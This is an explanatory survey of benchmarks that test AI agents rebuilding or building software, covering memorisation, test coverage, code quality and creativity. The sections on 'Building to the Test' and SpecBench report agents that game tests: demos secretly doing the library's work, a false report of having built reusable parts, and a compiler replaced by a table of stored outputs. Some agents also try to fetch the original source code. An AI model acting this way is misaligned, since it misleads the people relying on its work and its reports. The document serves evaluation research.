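A good score on one kind may not carry over to the next, because the agent may have depended on something that is missing there. A model that remembers SQLite's source code can't use that memory to rebuild the program in the vault. An agent that rebuilds the program in the vault by comparing outputs thousands of times has nothing to compare with when it builds from the standard published yesterday. And an agent could implement every standard perfectly without knowing what would help a particular person plan a month.

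The skills overlap, since all four kinds require working code, so success with one is some evidence about the others. Only tests of the other kinds can show how strong that evidence is. The table also doesn't rank the kinds by difficulty, because a builder with a one-sentence brief may choose a small program that is easy to write, while a builder with a full specification of a database has to implement all of it.

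### Zero2Repo: a written specification and nothing to compare with

Zero2Repo, published in October 2026 by a different group from ProgramBench's, gives the agent a detailed description of the software but no running program. Yang and colleagues took 17 open-source projects and had language models write a requirements document for each, based on its code, documentation and tests. The agent gets this document, the interface contract and an empty folder, and has two hours to rebuild the project. It can write its own tests, but it learns nothing about its score before it submits.

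The requirements are much more exact than a typical request for a new product. One task is to write a parser for TOML, a format for configuration files. The requirements document says that users of the parser may supply their own function for converting decimal numbers, but the parser must not use it for whole numbers. If the function returns a list, the parser must report a different kind of error from the one for an invalid file. Few people who commission a new parser would think of that last rule. It is in the document because the language models had a finished parser to describe.

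Yang and colleagues took several steps to make sure that the document and the tests agreed. A version of the original project had to pass every test, and deliberately broken or empty programs had to fail. Agents also made trial attempts at the tasks, and reviewers looked for gaps. They once found that the tools installed for the agent included a copy of the original project, which the agent could have used to find out the correct behavior.

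They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each combination once per task. The best, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 15 of the 17 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 in the OpenCode harness solved 14. Each of these two models solved three fewer tasks when it ran in a different harness, but single runs cannot show how much of that difference was due to chance. No combination solved a task based on a library of navigation filters, which estimate position and movement from sensor readings.

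Most of the programs that failed came close to passing. Of the 121 submissions that failed after a complete set of tests, 95 (79%) passed at least 90% of the tests, including 23 that passed at least 99%. GPT-6 Astra's two failures in Codex passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Another 51 runs never received a complete test result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything. If those runs count as failures, the share of failures that passed at least 90% of the tests falls to 55%.

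So the best agents don't need to query a program when the document is exact enough. This is stronger evidence about written specifications than ProgramBench or MirrorCode can provide, but weaker evidence about unbuilt programs, because every requirement came from software that already worked. People writing a new standard have no such software to check their text against.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately chose well-known projects for the first 11 tasks. They replaced the projects' names but didn't expect this to stop a model from recognising them. Across all 18 combinations, agents succeeded in 51% of their attempts at these 11 tasks and 31% of their attempts at the other six. Familiarity might explain the gap, but the six also differ in programming language and subject, and one of them is the navigation task that no agent solved. The strongest combination showed hardly any gap, solving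 ten of the 11 well-known tasks and five of the other six. Yang and colleagues plan to take later tasks from newly published projects and, where possible, private ones, which would test the effect of familiarity more directly.

### Is running a program like questioning a product manager?

One possible defence of ProgramBench is that its agents have to discover the specification rather than receive a finished description. Yang and colleagues make this point in the ProgramBench paper through a comparison with a product manager. Epoch AI, however, says that the program, documentation and example tests in MirrorCode together form a precise specification. Both descriptions are fair, because the specification is precise but the agent has to extract it.

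The comparison holds for choosing questions, since both the agent and the developer have to think of them. Each answer may raise a new question, and a good developer asks first about the things most likely to upset the design. An agent asks a good question when it runs `cal 9 1752` because it knows that Britain skipped 11 days that month. This suggests that rebuilding involves more than turning a description into code, at least when the agent can run the original but has no large set of examples.

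The comparison with product managers holds less well for the answers. A program answers every question immediately, and in ProgramBench the answers that count towards the score are also consistent. Product managers take time, change their minds and disagree with their colleagues. Some of their answers depend on how much work the developer says a feature would take.

Testing the original program also gives different information from asking a product manager. Running `cal 83` shows that the program prints the year 83, but not whether users want that, which an agent making a copy doesn't need to know. A product manager who heard that people kept typing 83 when they meant 1983 might change the rule. Similarly, if an agent tries a command that the original lacks, it gets an error message, which it should reproduce. A product manager asked about the same command might add it as a new feature.

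Most importantly, an existing program always contains the answer to a question about its behavior, but a product manager may not know what a new program should do. Suppose a developer working on the monthly planner asks what should happen in February to an event set for the 31st. If nobody has thought about it, asking more questions won't uncover an answer. The developer and product manager can ask users, who may not have thought about it either, or they can pick a rule, release the planner, and see whether people miss appointments.

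## Telling reconstruction from memory of the original code

An agent could produce a perfect copy of SQLite by working out how SQLite behaves, or by remembering how its developers wrote it. Both copies would get the same score, but only the first would be evidence that the agent could rebuild a program it had never seen.

Models could plausibly rely on memory in these tests, because the programs are mostly open-source projects and companies that train language models collect public code. Evaluators choose such projects because they need the source code to build the program, write tests and measure coverage. Yang and colleagues report that the median ProgramBench project was 7.9 years old and had 2,124 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Popular code also appears in other people's copies, tutorials and forum answers, so a model may have been trained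 on parts of it many times. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from reading the source code during the test, but it doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

### Remembering the text and remembering the logic

In verbatim memorisation, a model reproduces code from its training data exactly or almost exactly. In functional memorisation, it reproduces what the code does but writes it differently, perhaps with new variable names or a table in place of a chain of conditions. A search for matching text can find verbatim copies but will usually miss functional ones.

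Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. A model may write a function that resembles one in its training data because that is the obvious way to write it. To separate memory from skill, they compared two versions of Olmo-3-32B, saved before and after a late stage of its training. Olmo's developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, which the makers of most leading models do not.

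The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines, in five programming languages, from the data used in that late stage. They kept those that another language model judged to contain meaningful logic, such as a company's business rules. Each version of Olmo had to complete a function given its name, its inputs and some of the code above it, but no description of what it should do. An AI agent then ran the original function and both attempts on about ten inputs.

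Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorised if the later version's attempt matched the original on at least 80% of the inputs without closely matching its text, and the earlier version's attempt matched on less than 80%. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version arranged the code quite differently but matched the original on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version matched it on none. No programmer could work out those values from the function's name, so skill is unlikely to explain the later version's result.

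Olmo-3-32B had functionally memorised 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the language. Near-verbatim memorisation was rarer, at 0.3% to 1.0% across all the models in the study. A text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the agent had flagged by running them. Of the functions that the text comparison did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the originals, and the matching text was often just comments or routine code.

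These percentages could overstate or understate how much the model remembered. The later version had also trained on other material, which may have made it a better programmer, so it may have worked out some functions that the earlier version could not. But the earlier version had already seen some of the same code, and the method leaves out anything that both versions remembered.

The percentages also can't show how much of SQLite or FFmpeg a leading model remembers. Meeus and colleagues tested single functions and found that Olmo-3-32B memorised more than a smaller model trained on the same data, so still larger models may memorise even more. Repetition in the training data matters too. The Python functions that the model reproduced in behaviour but not in text had, on average, 83 counterparts in the training data that did similar things with different wording, compared with 14 for functions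 it reproduced in neither way.

That last result makes memory harder to separate from skill. A model that has seen 83 versions of a date calculation may have learned how programmers usually calculate dates, which would also help it with an unseen program. A rebuilding score is misleading only when the model remembers the odd choices of one particular program, which wouldn't help it with others. A test that only checks whether the model has seen similar code can't distinguish these two kinds of memory.

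### How much of the original text appears in the copies

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, looked for verbatim memorisation in whole programs. Their benchmark has 186 tasks, each based on a public GitHub project. The agent gets a written specification and an empty folder, with no internet connection and no copy of the original to run. After the tests, the researchers split the agent's code and the original into every possible sequence of 12 tokens, here mostly names, numbers and symbols. If *G* is the collection of sequences in the agent's code and *R* the collection in the original, the overlap is

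|*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|.

An overlap of 100% would mean that everything the agent wrote also appears in the original, but the agent could still have reproduced only part of the original.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with more than 50% overlap | Highest overlap on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 25 | 98% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 30 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 0 | 14% |
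| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 24 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 0 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 4 | 95% |

Three of the Claude models clearly reproduced some of the original code from memory. An agent without access to a project's code will not match 98% of it by chance. But eight of the 13 models tested never matched more than 50% of the original code on any task, and some of those still did well. GPT-5.6 Terra solved almost exactly as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, with no cases of high overlap.

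The table also gives a rough upper limit on how much verbatim memory could have helped. If Opus 5 would have failed all 25 of its high-overlap tasks without verbatim memory, its score would drop from 67.7% to about 54%, still third among the 13 models. The true effect is probably smaller, because a model can fail a task despite high overlap. Opus 5 solved high-overlap tasks 9.6 percentage points more often than the rest, Opus 4.8 solved them 5.3 points more often, and Fable 5 solved them 0.6 points less often. Memory may still help despite these small gaps, because the programs that models remember best may also be harder to build.

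Epoch AI screened the programs in MirrorCode for signs that the models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes from these results that memory does not explain most of the scores.

This conclusion seems reasonable. The failures show that remembering parts of a program was not enough to rebuild it. The successes suggest that memory was not necessary either, if the screen can detect functional memorisation, which a search for matching text would mostly miss. Estimating how much memory helped would require comparing programs of similar size and difficulty, some of which the models remember and some of which they don't. With only 25 programs, there would be few to compare.

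Once a benchmark is public, later models may train on its tasks or on published copies that earlier agents made. Epoch AI's three private programs also protect against this. Two of them count towards the leaderboard, and a model that had trained on the public tasks would have no advantage from that training on those two. Two programs are too few to measure the advantage, though.

### Why different text does not rule out memory

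GPT-5.6 Sol's low overlap does not rule out all copying. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of changes to existing projects, ran a similar check comparing agents' successful changes with the human ones. The two shared too little text for verbatim copying, but the paper cautions that this does not rule out memorisation.

A dispute over software licences has since led researchers to test how much a low similarity score can prove. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how a file encodes its text, used a coding agent to rewrite the library and released the new version under a more permissive licence. The library's original author objected that the old licence still applied because the people behind the rewrite knew the old code. The maintainer replied that JPlag, a code plagiarism detector, had found a similarity of at most 1.29% between the two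 versions.

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents the full source code of six Python projects and asked for rewrites from the ground up. Each agent rewrote each project three times, making 54 rewrites. JPlag scored 42 of them below 25% similarity, including six below 5%. The researchers had written five or six tests for each project, and 34 of the 42 low-scoring rewrites passed all the tests for their project.

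The score also varied widely between identical attempts. Three runs of the same Claude model on one project, with the same instructions, scored 48%, 2% and 39%. For every combination of agent and project, at least one of the three rewrites scored below 25%. Anyone who wants a low score can therefore run an agent a few times and publish the lowest result.

Moumoula and colleagues then looked for subtler traces of the originals. The rewrites used 54% of the outside packages that the originals had used, while unrelated projects used only 10%. But one of the researchers had also written a new program for each of the six tasks without copying from the original, and these programs used 54% of the packages too. A face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same image libraries whoever writes it. The comparison is weaker because this researcher had read the originals beforehand, but it still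 shows how easily one can mistake similarities that a task requires for traces of a particular program.

If an agent that can see the source code can write a version that shares only 2% of it, an agent that remembers the code can too. The low overlap in E2E-SWE therefore rules out large-scale verbatim copying but not functional memorisation. It is still somewhat better evidence against memorisation than low overlap in one of these rewrites, because Moumoula and colleagues told their agents to change the architecture, while an agent in a rebuilding test has no reason to disguise what it remembers.

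Companies that want to copy a program without infringing its copyright sometimes use a "clean room". One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never read the code builds the new program from that specification. In a rebuilding benchmark, the model takes the place of the second team, but nobody can be sure it hasn't read the original code. Moumoula and colleagues point out that one can control and record what is in an agent's workspace, but can't enforce the same separation on the model's training data.

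### Making memory harder to use

Evaluators can also change the task to make memory less useful. In a second ProgramBench experiment, Yang and colleagues required models to write each copy in a different programming language from the original. A model that relied on verbatim memory should have done worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did do worse, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other four models hardly changed.

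Besides limiting what models could copy from memory, the rule raised the share of copies written in Python from 36% to 51%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it pushed some models into a language they handle better. It may have pushed the two Claude models into languages they handle less well. Opus 4.6, at least, seems unlikely to have lost much by being unable to copy text, because its overlap in E2E-SWE never exceeded 33%. Half of the copies in the main ProgramBench experiment already used a different language from the original, so for many tasks the rule changed nothing.

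Even a clear drop in scores would have been hard to interpret. Epoch AI's leaderboard has most programs rebuilt in both Go and Ada, and a model that did worse in Ada might have been unable to use code it had memorised, or might just have been trained on less Ada code. Changing the language also does little to counter functional memorisation, since a model that has memorised how a C program works can write the same steps in Rust.

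SWE-AGI controls more strongly for verbatim memory by using MoonBit, a language with few published programs. Zhang and colleagues also chose kinds of software that hardly existed in MoonBit, including a decoder for WebAssembly (a format for running programs in web browsers) and a solver for logic problems. Each task takes roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 tasks, followed by GPT-5.2-Codex with 17, Claude Opus 4.6 with 15, and Claude Opus 4.5 with 10. All four models completed the six easiest tasks.

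These scores are good evidence that a model can write a large program without remembering its text, because in most cases there was no MoonBit text to remember. They are weaker evidence that the model worked out the program's logic itself, since it could translate a parser it remembers from another language. The agents could also search the web. Zhang and colleagues argue that searching helps less when no similar MoonBit program exists, but an agent could still find a good parser in another language and follow its design.

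Yang and colleagues replaced the projects' names in Zero2Repo, renamed parts of the interfaces, and ran an automatic search for any clues they had missed. Some clues remain. In the TOML task, for example, the agent has to write a function called `loads` with an option called `parse_float`, the same names used in the TOML parser in Python's standard library. Many of the details that make a specification precise enough to build from can also reveal which project it describes.

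A better approach may be to change the correct answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Memorize or Generalize?*, tried this on short Python exercises, using small models that are now well out of date. They had a language model change the logic of each solution and then edit the exercise as little as possible to match. A model that had only memorised the original exercise would give the old answer, which was now wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 61.5% of the original exercises but only 44.2% of the altered ones. The altered exercises do not seem to have been much harder, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly better on them, solving 42.0% compared with 40.7% of the originals.

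An evaluator could do the same with a whole program by changing some of its rules in the source code, recompiling it and giving the agent the altered version to run. Suppose the altered `cal` left eleven days out of September 1852 instead of September 1752. An agent that tested both months would copy the new rule. An agent whose copy still left the days out of 1752 would have relied on what it already knew. With enough such changes, an evaluator could count how often an agent follows the program it was given and how often the one it remembers. ProgramBench would be well suited to this, because its creators already compile every program from source.

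### When agents go looking for the source code

Some agents also try to obtain the original code during the task, as Yang and colleagues found when they allowed internet access in ProgramBench. Some try even when the internet is blocked. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes tests on public C and C++ projects in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original code in half of its attempts at the task, and the other agents did so in at most 3.5% of theirs. They never succeeded because they had no network access.

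An agent that could recall a whole program accurately would have little reason to look it up, so these attempts suggest that agents often remember the code incompletely. That would fit GPT-5.6 Sol's low overlap in E2E-SWE. But programmers often look up code they know fairly well, and a model trained on their work may do the same.

Models' statements about their own memory don't settle the question either. In the same C and C++ tests, 64.0% of GLM 5.3's reasoning traces (the text a model produces while working towards an answer) included a statement that it recalled the original code. The researchers could not easily check these statements because they did not know which version of the code the model was recalling. In E2E-SWE, code from the earlier GLM-5.2 never overlapped with an original by more than 16%. A model may therefore write that it remembers a program and still produce quite different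 code, because it remembers only the logic or because the statement is wrong.

### Rebuilding a program that no model could remember

The most direct way to rule out memory is to use a program that no model could have seen, such as an internal tool that a company wrote after the model's training ended and never published. Success on many such programs would be strong evidence that the model can rebuild software without having seen its code, which would matter to a company that has lost the source code of an old system. It wouldn't show that the model could decide what an unspecified program should do, because the agent would still be copying a working program whose purpose somebody else had chosen.

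## Passing the tests without delivering the software requested

Even a copy made without memory of the original may not be what someone asked for. Suppose a company wants `cal` as a library, so that its booking and payroll systems can both call it to lay out a month. An agent could instead deliver a single command that prints every month correctly. It would pass any test that compares printed calendars, but the two systems would have no library to call.

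The tests in this example check only things that the company wants, and a correct library with a small command on top would pass them all. But they can't show whether another program can use the code, because that doesn't affect the printed calendar.

### When the demo does the library's work

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), who work at Microsoft, gave agents a request much like the company's. The agents had to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, a collection of interface parts used in Office 365 and Teams. The original has about 5,800 lines of code and lets people sort columns, select rows, resize columns and navigate by keyboard. It works with React, a framework for building web pages, and the new version had to work with Angular, a different framework. The researchers asked for a library of separate, reusable parts and explicitly ruled out "monolithic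 demos". Unlike in ProgramBench, the agents could read the original source code and use the internet.

The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser, for example by clicking a column heading and checking the order of the rows. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests need a demo, a small web application that puts the table on a page. The original passed all 222 tests, and a correct Angular library would too if the demo used it.

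Two agents attempted the task in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in all. Under the first condition, the agent had no tests and decided for itself when it had finished. Under the second, it could run the tests and see their names and results but not their code, and its instructions included a warning to treat them as an aid, not the goal. Under the third, it had the same access to the tests but no warning, and its instructions were to fix failures until the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

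Afterwards, Ma and colleagues traced selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation through each agent's code. They counted how many of these four functions the demo handled without using the library.

| Condition | Agent | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Functions that bypassed the library, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
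| Tests, with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests, with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

When the agents didn't have the tests, they delivered real libraries, but with gaps. They checked their work with unit tests, which run small pieces of code without clicking or dragging anything in a browser. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided it didn't need one. Its library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

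Of the 12 runs given the tests, 11 scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT-5.5 run, never used the tests and scored 161, about the same as the runs without them. But in seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the demo did some of the library's work. In 12 cases, the library had code for a function, but the demo used its own version instead. In another eight, the library had no working code for the function. One GPT-5.5 run put everything into a single 1,758-line file, with no library, and then reported that it had built the table's reusable parts.

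A company that installed one of these libraries couldn't tell from the score that its tables wouldn't sort, or that they would run sorting code no browser test had checked.

### Switching the library off

To confirm what they had found by reading the code, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries. They replaced the code that carried out a function, such as changing a column's width, with code that did nothing, keeping the names and inputs the same so that the program would still compile. They then reran the tests for that function. If the demo depends on the library, some of those tests should fail.

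In a Claude run that had scored 222, disabling the library's resizing code cut the number of resizing tests passed from 29 to 17, but in a GPT-5.5 run with the same score, all 29 still passed. The researchers disabled each of the 12 pieces of library code that the demos did not use, and the test results never changed. As a control, they disabled three pieces that the demos did use, and tests failed each time.

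The agents' notes give some idea of how this happened, but they are a poor guide to what an agent will deliver. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library had no working code for three of the four functions. In another, Claude planned to find the "minimum implementation needed" for the tests but produced a demo that used the library throughout. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the agents knowingly took a shortcut or failed to see that their work fell short of the request.

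This is a small study of one table, and both models have since been replaced by their makers. Claude bypassed the library in two of its six runs with tests available, both without the warning, so the warning may have helped it. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of six. If the two agents were equally prone to the problem, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

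The evidence that the tests made a difference is stronger. All seven affected runs were among the 12 with tests available, which would have about a 2.5% chance of happening if the tests had no effect. However, access to the tests also gave the agents a reason to build a demo. For the six runs without tests, the researchers wrote the demos themselves and made them call the library, so the agents had no demo in which to put the behaviour. Asking agents for both a library and a demo, without offering the tests, would show how much of the problem comes from the tests.

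The tests seem to have affected the rest of Claude's work too. Its three runs without the tests each included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of its six runs with the tests included either, even the four in which the demo used the library properly.

### Features that work alone but not together

The browser tests covered the table's behaviour well but couldn't show where the code for it was. Tests can also miss behaviour, even when they check every feature. *SpecBench*, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI, measured how much they miss. It is unrelated to the benchmark of design proposals by Hamblin and colleagues, which has the same name.

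Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then combine the same features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check that a query can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the researchers' own version of each program passes both sets of tests. They measure the difference

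Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most of the experiments, which used models from early 2026, but they scored much lower on the hidden tests. For Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, the average gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had it search for improvements.

The gap was often wider for larger programs. The widest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues fitted a trend to the 90th percentile, the gap that nine runs in ten stay below, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The trend describes the worst runs, not typical ones, and size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A large program made of independent parts can be easier than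 a small one whose parts depend on each other.

One reason for the trend may be that the number of feature pairs grows faster than the number of features. A program with 10 features has 45 possible pairs, and one with 100 has 4,950. The number of tests that check one feature at a time grows tenfold, but the number of pairs grows 110-fold. Most pairs never interact, but a larger program has more that do.

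In one run of the database task, the agent wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering. The result passed every visible test but only about 35% of the hidden ones. The grouping code didn't handle columns that a join had added, so a query that used both failed. Each part looked correct by itself, but the program had no shared record of which columns existed.

Deliberate cheating was rare but could be extreme. One agent, assigned to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up the stored output for each program it recognised. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the lookup table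 instead because it did better on the visible tests.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the gap a measure of "reward hacking", which usually means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The term fits the table of stored answers better than the faulty database, which could have been an honest attempt at a difficult task. The gap by itself is also a poor measure of quality, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

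The researchers then added some combined tests to the visible set. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though this task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. More tests seem to help when an agent has missed a problem it can fix, and to help less when the combinations are hard to get right.

Human supervision didn't remove the problem either. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues ran the same compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human guidance. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The large test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs, so nothing prompted the agent to reject invalid ones.

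### Can agents write the missing tests themselves?

An agent could avoid some of these faults by writing better tests of its own. This matters most for new software, because an agent with no original to run has to work out from the specification both what to test and what the correct result is.

*TestSuiteBench* measures this skill on 165 of the programs in ProgramBench. The agent gets a detailed specification, typically about 5,600 words, and has to write a full set of tests without seeing any version of the program. The researchers then run the tests on the original program and on an average of 74 faulty versions, each deliberately made to break one requirement. Good tests pass on the original and fail on the faulty versions.

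In a separate experiment, the same agents built programs from the same specifications, and the researchers scored those programs with their own reference tests.

| Model | Faulty versions caught | Agent's tests that pass on the original | Reference tests passed by the agent's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
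| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The best agents understood the specifications well, since nearly all their tests checked for the right answer. Their weakness was in choosing what to test. One specification requires a code search command to accept several files at once, and a faulty version ignored every file after the first. Opus 5 caught the fault because it had written a test with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it had tested the command with only one. Sol wrote only about a fifth as many tests as the reference sets contain. Even combined, the tests from Opus 5, Sol and Gemini missed 41% of the faulty versions.

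Access to the original program hardly helped Sol catch faults. When the researchers gave it the program along with the specification, the share of its tests with the right answer rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol mainly struggled to think of inputs, which supports the suggestion that agents did better on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench partly because MirrorCode gave them hundreds of inputs to try.

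*TestSuiteBench*'s conclusion that agents can build software they can't verify is a little too strong, because the two percentages measure different things. The researchers deliberately made the faults narrow, and 73% of the faulty versions fail only one reference test, out of a typical set of 679. An ordinary bug may affect many features at once and be much easier to catch. The reference tests catch every fault only because the researchers built the faults around them, so nobody knows how many a skilled human tester would find.

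The researchers' specifications are also more helpful than most. On 30 programs with extensive developer documentation, Sol caught 25.5% of the faults when working from the researchers' specifications and 4.0% when working from the developers' documentation. A description of a program that nobody has built yet is likely to be even vaguer than that documentation.

### Adding to a program as requirements arrive

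Tests of behaviour also can't show how easy a program would be to change later. In a rebuilding task, the agent can find out at the start everything the finished program has to do, and its work ends when the copy is complete. It never has to add a feature it didn't know about when it chose the program's structure. The copies agents wrote for ProgramBench tended to have a few long functions in one folder, but no agent had to extend them.

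In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) make the agent build on its own early decisions. They wrote 36 problems by hand, some inspired by existing software, and divided each into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. The agent builds a program for the first stage. At each later stage, it gets a new specification and has to extend its own code without any record of the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests or its score.

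In one problem, the agent must write a tool for searching code. The first stage requires only text searches in Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. An agent that scatters rules about Python throughout the program will have to rewrite much of it when the second stage adds JavaScript and C++.

The strict score counts a stage as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that stage and every earlier one. GPT-6 Astra ranks first on this measure in *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, one of the project's funders. The model solved 32 of the 196 stages (16.3%), only three more than the older GPT-5.5. If the tests from earlier stages don't count, the best result is 32.1%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the core tests, which cover only what the specification states or shows,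 in 74.0% of the stages.

The newest models on the leaderboard usually get the main functions working but miss something else. Their strict scores are low partly because the benchmark uses the same all-or-nothing rule as ProgramBench, and because one early mistake can spoil every later stage. The low scores alone don't show that the agents structured their code badly.

Orlanski and colleagues therefore also measured the code itself. For each function *f*, they counted the number of separate paths through it, *C*(*f*), and its lines of code, *L*(*f*), and gave it the weight

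*m*(*f*) = *C*(*f*) × √*L*(*f*).

They define erosion as the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten small functions with two paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a weight of 200 and the small ones 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%. They also measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns.

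Across the 15 models in the paper, erosion rose during 77% of the attempts. In one, Opus 4.7 kept adding to a 38-line main function until it had 240 lines. The researchers compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects by human programmers, and erosion rose in 53% of those. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the human projects.

Newer models do better on some of these measures. Snorkel AI lists a verbosity of 0.16 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, which is slightly below the human average. Astra's erosion is still 0.56, and GPT-6 Sol's is above 0.75.

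It isn't clear how much these measures matter for the next change to a program. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, the erosion in its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But the share of stages it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, which suggests that tangled code wasn't the main reason for the failures. Tidier code might help only after many more than eight changes, or when a person has to read it. A more direct test would give several agents the same new requirement, with some starting from a tidy program and others from a tangled one that behaves identically.

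Evaluators could adapt rebuilding benchmarks to study this too, because many of the original programs went through a series of releases. An agent could rebuild an early version of SQLite, then be given the next version and asked to update its copy to match. Evaluators could still check its work against the original, but the agent would have to handle requirements it hadn't planned for.

Project maintainers also look for things that tests leave out. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of a sample of patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. On Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, which also checks whether new code follows the project's conventions, Claude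 Opus 5.5 has a "basic" solve rate of 61.8% and a "tasteful" solve rate of 39.3%.

The most direct way to check a library is to have somebody else use it. Snorkel AI also publishes results for LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design libraries for other agents to use. Sorting code hidden in a demo wouldn't help an agent pass, because the other agents have to use the library itself. Opus 5.5 has the highest pass rate, at 48.9%.

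## What is new in an AI-built copy: the case of Claude's C compiler

Chris Lattner, an engineer who has spent much of his career on compilers, found nothing new in Claude's C Compiler, a large program that AI agents wrote in early 2026. A program can lack new ideas even if it does everything its user asked for and its code is tidy and not reproduced from memory. How much this counts against the agents depends on what would count as new and how much of the program they were free to invent.

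### Two meanings of "new"

Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new and valuable. An idea is *P-creative*, or psychologically new, if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before. It is *H-creative*, or historically new, if nobody has had it before. If a student works out a way to sort a list without knowing that textbooks already describe it, the idea is P-creative but not H-creative.

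It is hard to tell whether a language model has been P-creative, because the idea may have come from its training data. H-creativity is easier to check, since an expert can compare the program with earlier ones without knowing where the ideas came from.

Boden also describes three ways of arriving at a new idea. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. A calendar program that also shows the tides would be a modest example in software. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, such as a way to speed up compiled code without changing how compilers divide up their work.

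*Transformational* creativity changes one of the rules. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop the assumption that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms to describe benzene as a ring. Programmers similarly dropped the rule that a compiler must finish before the program starts. A compiler that works while the program is running can use information about what the program is doing.

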